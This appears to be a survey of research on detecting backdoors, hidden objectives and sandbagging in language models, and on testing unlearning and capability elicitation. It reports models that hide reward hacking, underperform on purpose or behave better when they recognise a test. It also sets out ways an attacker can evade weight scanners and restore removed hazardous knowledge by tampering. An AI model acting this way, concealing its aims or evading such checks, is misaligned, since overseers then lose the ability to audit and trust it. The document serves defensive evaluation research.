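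This probe identified prompts on which the model was about to write insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text used to build it mentioned code or dates. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and behaviours, and the same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers found that whether the model would misbehave was one of the most prominent differences among its activations, which is why many directions could detect it. They warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a prominent difference.

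The probe also requires a prompt that contains the trigger. An auditor who never writes "2024" will see only low scores, and those scores are correct because the model is about to behave well on each of those prompts.

Researchers in the TrojAI programme took 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and trained probes on labelled examples with and without the trigger. The AUROC at the best layer for each trigger had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Some of these probes might just have recognised a word. When the clean examples included the last word of the trigger, probes on the model's input embeddings did no better than chance, but accuracy had nearly reached its full level by about the fourth layer.

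Searching learned features for the trigger without labelled examples was less successful. The TrojAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". The active features changed when the trigger was present, but they changed similarly for harmless inputs, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any feature represented the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) compared prompts containing known triggers with controls and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so removing them would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

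### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it through trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, which covered image classifiers, language tasks, game-playing agents and malware detectors. But methods that worked in one domain often failed in another, and their report describes large language models as an unsolved problem because these models accept so many possible inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in one earlier competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did.

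Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
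2. Collect the strings that recur most often in the output.
3. Score each candidate string for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, it makes the output more predictable, and it makes the model's usual answer less likely.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

In tests on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 41 of the backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent. In most of the missed cases, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

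All these triggers were fixed strings, and most of the models gave a fixed reply. The last step also relied on tests for two kinds of behaviour, one measuring how similar the replies to different prompts became and the other counting vulnerabilities in code. The scanner needs no knowledge of the particular behaviour, but a backdoor that subtly changed a model's medical advice might escape both tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it as one defence among several.

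A trigger can also be a topic or a tone instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. When the researchers had this model generate 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner would often fail on such triggers, although the researchers used only one sampling setting and so did not fully test the scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from knowledge of the bad behaviour. They looked for activation changes that would produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with learned features to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

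### Scanning the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It requires the original model from which someone made the suspect by fine-tuning, and about five harmless fine-tunes of the same original. If W is a weight matrix in the suspect and W₀ the same matrix in the original, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ contains everything the fine-tuning changed there. For each token t, the method measures how strongly ΔW acts on that token, which gives a score s(t). It then computes

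z(t) = (s(t) − mean of s(t) in the harmless models) / (standard deviation of s(t) in the harmless models).

The adjustment matters because fine-tuning amplifies some of the same tokens regardless of what the model is trained to do. The raw scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. With the adjustment, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens in a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:".

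Khilar then tried to defeat the method, and succeeded:

| Scan | Backdoors tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fixed string, fixed reply | 36 of 41 |
| Microsoft | Fixed string, insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Khilar | Short phrase, ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Khilar | The attacker leaves the scanned layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Khilar | The attacker leaves more layers unchanged, then adds unrelated changes to them | 0 of 16 |
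| Khilar | The attacker trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

In the last row, the backdoors still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't fall. The method also detects a side effect of the backdoor instead of its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time, so a model can lack the side effect and still have the backdoor. The experiments used a synthetic task and models with fewer than a billion parameters. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis in general becomes much less effective on large models.

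How much a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor depends on what the attacker did. Suppose one in 100 models on a website has a backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests, and the scanner catches 87 percent of them without false alarms. About one in 780 of the models that pass will still have a backdoor. If the attackers have read the paper and trained their models to evade the scanner, the figure could be close to one in 100, as it was before the scan.

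### Ruling out a class of triggers

For small networks, researchers can do better than scanning. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines random sampling with formal verification to show that a classifier of handwritten digits has no trigger of a limited size that works at least a certain proportion of the time. Let T be the set of permitted triggers, such as all patches up to a certain size, and let x + t be image x with trigger t added. The claim is that

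Pr(f(x + t) = target) < θ for every t in T,

where x is a random image and θ is a chosen success rate. This is universal over triggers but distributional over images.

Suppose some patch works on 90 percent of images. It then works on all five images in a random sample with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If a verifier proves that no permitted patch works on all five, either no such patch exists or the sample included an image on which the patch fails. If the patch exists, the chance that four random samples in a row all include such an image is 0.41⁴, or about 3 percent. With the two techniques combined, the verifier still has to consider every permitted patch, but only on a few images at a time.

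The researchers could verify most of the clean networks they tried, and they generated working triggers for backdoored networks. A proof of this kind does not rule out larger patches, triggers that aren't patches, or triggers with a success rate below θ. An attacker who needs to fool the classifier only once could use one of these.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not remove the problem entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as a slightly different loan amount, guarantees approval, and then sell this service to applicants.

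They prove two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, the company can put a backdoor in any classifier such that the bank, if it can only submit applications and see the decisions, cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Second, for certain simple kinds of network, the company can add a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can tell these altered networks from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing.

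The stronger result also limits proofs that a backdoor is absent. Suppose an efficient test certified 10 percent of the honest networks and never certified one with a backdoor. Anyone could then use the certificate to tell the two groups apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient test that never certifies a backdoored network must therefore refuse to certify almost every honest network of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues see a similar obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust to small changes in its input. The customer could avoid the obstacle by checking that the company carried out the agreed training procedure honestly, instead of inspecting the finished network.

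The result for auditors who have the weights does not cover language models trained in the usual way, although Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. It also assumes an attacker with more control than one who can only add bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of examples, which mark whether each input should activate the backdoor. If training on these examples installs the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can closely approximate the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

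This is reassuring for someone who has already seen the backdoor activate many times and wants to block every variant of the trigger. It doesn't help an auditor who has no triggered examples. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when it appears in an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender in which all functions output 0 or 1.

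1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the function completely and run it on samples from D, but doesn't know what the other function looks like.

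The random choice in step 2 is essential. An attacker who knew x* from the start could use functions that, like the 20-bit trigger neuron, each output 1 on a single string. The clean function would output 1 on x*, and the backdoored one would output 1 on some other string. In both cases, the defender would receive such a function and an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

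With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning is at best

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender draws some samples, labels them with the function received, learns from them what the output on the current input should be, and compares this prediction with the actual output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable.

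If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the defender can draw a set of about 200,000 samples each time. At least 80 percent of these sets contain no input on which f and f* differ, and a prediction from such a set is wrong at most 0.05 percent of the time. If d is a billion, the same defence needs an ε well below one in a billion. The attacker's function has to be normal on almost all inputs for the defender to notice its unusual output on the trigger.

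This defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that is efficient to learn. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every possible network.

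A defender can win without learning anything when the functions are decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, following the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the inputs are random bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after j checks in f and k checks in f*, then f and f* also differ on every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked. These inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so j + k must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more checks deep.

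A random input reaches such a deep leaf in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The trigger is also random, so its leaf in f is almost certainly shallower, and its leaf in f* must be the deep one. The defender only has to run the tree on the current input and reject it if the path is too long.

### Flagging what the explanation leaves out

Christiano and colleagues call the defence for trees mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its output. They hope for something similar in neural networks, where the mechanism that responds to a trigger would be active on the trigger but inactive on most other inputs.

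Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to build such a defence. Researchers explain a model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then flag any new input whose output depends on something outside the explanation. In the simplest version, the explanation is a circuit C, and M_C is the model with everything outside C ablated. The monitor flags x if

|M(x) − M_C(x)| > τ

for some threshold τ. A circuit found on ordinary prompts leaves out any head that responds only to a trigger. A monitor can use that omission, because ablating the head changes the output only on prompts with the trigger.

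*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that, unlike most backdoor detection, mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't assume that a rare word or pattern causes the unusual behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROC on language models with three kinds of backdoor: one with a simple trigger, one with a trigger that depended on context, and one trained with a penalty for distinctive activations. Detectors that compare activations also did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, but training with the penalty can defeat them.

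Unusual behaviour can come from an ordinary mechanism. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that learned in pretraining to switch languages in response to a trigger. The heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language, with shared heads making up 18% to 43% of the two groups combined. A circuit that explained ordinary French text would include the shared heads, so it might also reproduce the triggered switch to French, in which case the monitor would not flag it.

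A monitor replaces the claim that M behaves normally on every x in X with a separate claim about each input x₁, x₂, … that arrives. Nobody has to find the trigger in advance or consider inputs that no one will send. But the claim that the monitor would catch every trigger is also universal, so operators who want a guarantee before deployment must still prove a claim about every input, now for the model and monitor together. The defence game avoids this by requiring only a high probability of catching a randomly chosen trigger.

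The monitor also depends on the trusted inputs. If they include the trigger, the explanation will treat the backdoor as normal. If they are too narrow, harmless inputs will look anomalous. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a monitor on a model that answers a billion queries a day would raise a million false alarms a day. Someone must also be able to stop a flagged output before it does harm.

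Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where signs that training is over act as the trigger. The analogy is weakest in assuming that the trigger is chosen at random, because a deceptive model's architecture and training data would determine when it misbehaves. A defence that learns a more normal version of the model may also fail against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They think mechanistic defences might transfer better but say that few examples exist. For logical formulas, an obvious mechanistic defence is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. This check fails on a formula found by Thomas Read, which gives the wrong answer on a single input even though each gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

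## Showing that a capability or a hidden aim is absent

The claim that a model has no trigger ranges over inputs, but the claim that it lacks a capability also ranges over elicitation methods, including further training. Let s(Mₑ) again be the model's average score on the dangerous tasks after method e. The claim to establish is

s(Mₑ) < t for every e with cost(e) ≤ B,

where t is the score at which the capability becomes dangerous and B is a budget of money, computing time or training examples.

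Without the budget, the claim would be false for almost any model, because unlimited training can overwrite all the weights and so give the capability to any network large enough to hold it.

Showing that a model lacks a capability takes much stronger evidence than a low benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 260 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, which is about what guessing would give. If the questions are a random sample, its accuracy on all such questions is probably between 23 and 29 percent, but only with the prompt the testers used. That prompt is just one method of eliciting the capability. If the testers also try ten other prompts and three fine-tuning runs, they have covered 14 methods, and their highest score is a lower bound on what the best feasible method would achieve. Trying more methods can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

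*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the capability. Showing that a model doesn't possess a capability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those that are hard to find.

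### Models with a password

To measure how well fine-tuning brings out hidden capabilities, researchers need models known to have them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

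These results are encouraging, but they depended on good demonstrations. With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level reached with the password, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. For a capability that exceeds human expertise, evaluators might have no good demonstrations at all.

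Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, researchers generated 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers. This kind of training recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, and so it rarely produced a success to reward. If a model succeeded only once in a million attempts, there would be a 97 percent chance that all 32,000 answers failed, leaving nothing to reinforce.

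Capabilities that are hidden naturally may also be harder to bring out than these. In an experiment with very small transformers, models trained with a password from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

### Knowledge removed or only hidden

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what successful deletion would mean. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

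I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. A value of zero means that the weights would have been just as likely if the answer had been different. No attack on the weights could then recover the answer, whatever its budget, because the weights would contain nothing to recover.

This would be a universal claim over attacks, but nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real language model. Deeb and Roger test for leftover knowledge instead:

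1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and divide them into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Retrain the model on T and test it on V.

The facts in T can't teach the model the facts in V, so any improvement on V beyond what an uninformed model would get must come from knowledge still in the weights.

Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. The methods had mostly hidden facts learned in pretraining rather than removing them, since accuracy on those facts returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Guessing alone would give at least 25 percent on this measure, because the questions had four options.

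The test also worked on a model that the researchers knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back up to 83 percent.

A model that passes this retraining test may still contain the knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on one set of facts, T, might not reveal those in a separate set, V. The test also can't cover a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

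Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ask how much an attacker could get out of a model, whether or not the knowledge was still there. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B with hazardous biology knowledge suppressed, 64 of which they had made themselves, and attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous biology for the best version from each of four unlearning methods:

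| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored most of the rerouted model's knowledge. Someone who had tried only prompts would have found the model answering at close to chance and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The last method resisted tampering much better, but its models often struggled to write fluently, so it had removed a lot besides biology knowledge.

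Some of these attacks trained the model on biology papers, which may have retaught it what it had lost. That would matter for Deeb and Roger's question, but it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to release the weights.

Fine-tuning also usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The secret attacks did better on the other five, so a failed fine-tuning attack does not set an upper bound on what prompts can do.

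Researchers have since started to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, and measures how harmful a model becomes and how useful it remains. *K-Bench* (2026) extends unlearning tests to models that work as agents. It also covers methods that intervene while the model runs without changing its weights, and warns that these may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation unchanged.

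### Testing for deliberate underperformance

A model may also score badly because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

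| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly without training the models and two with training. Before it could train them, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

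For each test, the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the task where it underperformed, but the team ran out of time to try it. Training on other tasks did not help with Oak, so evaluators can't assume that bringing out one capability will bring out the rest.

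There were also false alarms. Baobab was benign, but its score on difficult science questions also rose by 10 points after training on one example. Yew was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made it seem large, so the blue team expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores, but they also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives, and the team didn't rely on them.

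The organisers wanted benign models that really lacked certain abilities, but they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability and wasn't hiding it. So they required every benign model to score within five points of the model it came from.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the test tasks. This is sensible because the purpose of a capability assessment is to measure the score a model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before. But their models had simple passwords, and a model that underperforms for other reasons might be harder to unlock. They also could not estimate a detection rate, because they had only one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games.

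### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor looking for a hidden aim may not know what the aim is or when it would affect the model's behaviour, whereas an evaluator looking for a capability at least knows which score to try to raise.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test of such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of reward hacking, or getting high scores from whatever grades it instead of doing the task as intended, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

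People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start afresh as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won this game 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42 percent.

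In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning the game. An outside auditor may not have access to either. The researchers had also developed the agents on the same game, so the results may look better than they would on a new one.

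Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of aims and habits by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They varied how they instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

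The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful added tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent. Interpretability tools were less useful overall. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

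Interpretability tools made a large difference in some cases, though. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Other tools did better, including one that describes activations in words, with which the agent succeeded in 14 runs. No interpretability tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but generating messages from imaginary users revealed the habit in 15 of 16 runs.

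Even useful evidence often failed to lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, and the autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of such problems. The agent still asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### What repeated audits can estimate

Suppose a model has a hidden aim with probability p, and an audit finds such an aim with probability q. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has a hidden aim after an audit finds nothing is

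p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

If the probability that a model has a hidden aim is 10 percent before an audit, a clean audit lowers it to 4.5 percent when the audit has a 58 percent chance of detecting such an aim, and to 8 percent when that chance is 22 percent. If the audit can't detect the kind of aim the model has, the chance of detection is zero and the probability stays at 10 percent.

Auditing games estimate q for planted aims, which may be easier or harder to find than unplanted ones. Researchers can plant only aims that they have thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas an aim that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. But they trained their models not to confess, and a model with an unplanted aim might conceal it less well. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours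 may be unrepresentative.

Repeated audits with known answers are much better for comparing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set of tools 896 times, so the gap between 35.5 and 58 percent on these models is unlikely to be due to chance. Average success across tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent depending on how they had trained the models, so tests that use only one kind of training may mislead.

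Repeating an audit on the same behaviours does not test it on other kinds of aim. Even if an auditor found all 14 behaviours every time, and these were a random sample from a larger collection, we could only be 95 percent confident that the auditor would miss no more than 19 percent of that collection. Nobody knows how to draw a random sample of the aims that training might produce by accident.

The benchmark also includes only models with a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to make ten guesses. It therefore measures how often an audit finds a planted behaviour, but not how often an auditor would correctly report that a model has none.

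### Interpretability findings in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Some of Anthropic's now include evidence from the model's internals. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that interpretability tools regularly revealed representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. This is an existence claim about the episodes Anthropic examined. The summary also says that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals, but this finding covers only what the search could reach.

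In an evaluation from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

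The 43 percent applies to the audit's transcripts, not to ordinary use. It also makes the rest of the audit harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not behave well in deployment. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment, but it shows how much a measured rate can depend on one sentence of the input.

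The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The report's alignment assessment also covers cheating and overreach.

### Claims limited by an attacker's budget

A developer can make a sound decision without proving that no method whatever would bring out a capability. The claim has to cover the attackers the developer is worried about, and what they can do depends on their access:

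| Attackers can | The claim must cover |
|---|---|
| Only send prompts | Every prompt they could find with their time and money |
| Use a fine-tuning service | Those prompts, after any training the service permits |
| Download the weights | Any change to the model that they can afford |

Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to structural engineering, where buildings must withstand loads several times greater than anyone expects. Suppose the likely attackers could use at most 1,000 training examples. If evaluators use 10,000 and their best method still leaves the model well below the dangerous score, an attacker would need a method that does more with 1,000 examples than the evaluators' best did with 10,000. Someone might invent such a method, so this isn't a proof, but it's much better evidence than the model failing a benchmark.

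Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing knowledge, since making it hard to reach may be enough. They still prefer removal because developers have tended to overestimate how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's recent releases rest on limited claims of this sort. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company judges that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic still released the model with expanded biological safeguards. For Claude Fable 5.1, it held its judgement about biological risk "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's safeguards. If the capability judgement is wrong, an attacker still has to get past the safeguards.

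The budget needs review as computing gets cheaper and attacks improve. The developer of a hosted model can retest it when someone publishes a new attack, and withdraw it if necessary. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a claim about an open model has to allow for the budgets of future attackers.

The risk from a hidden aim can't be measured by the effort an attacker would need to bring it out, because the model might act on it without any attacker. Limits on capability can still help, since a model that can't carry out a dangerous plan is less of a threat whatever its aims. To rely on those limits, evaluators need to know what the model could do if it tried, and a test shows this only if the model isn't holding back.
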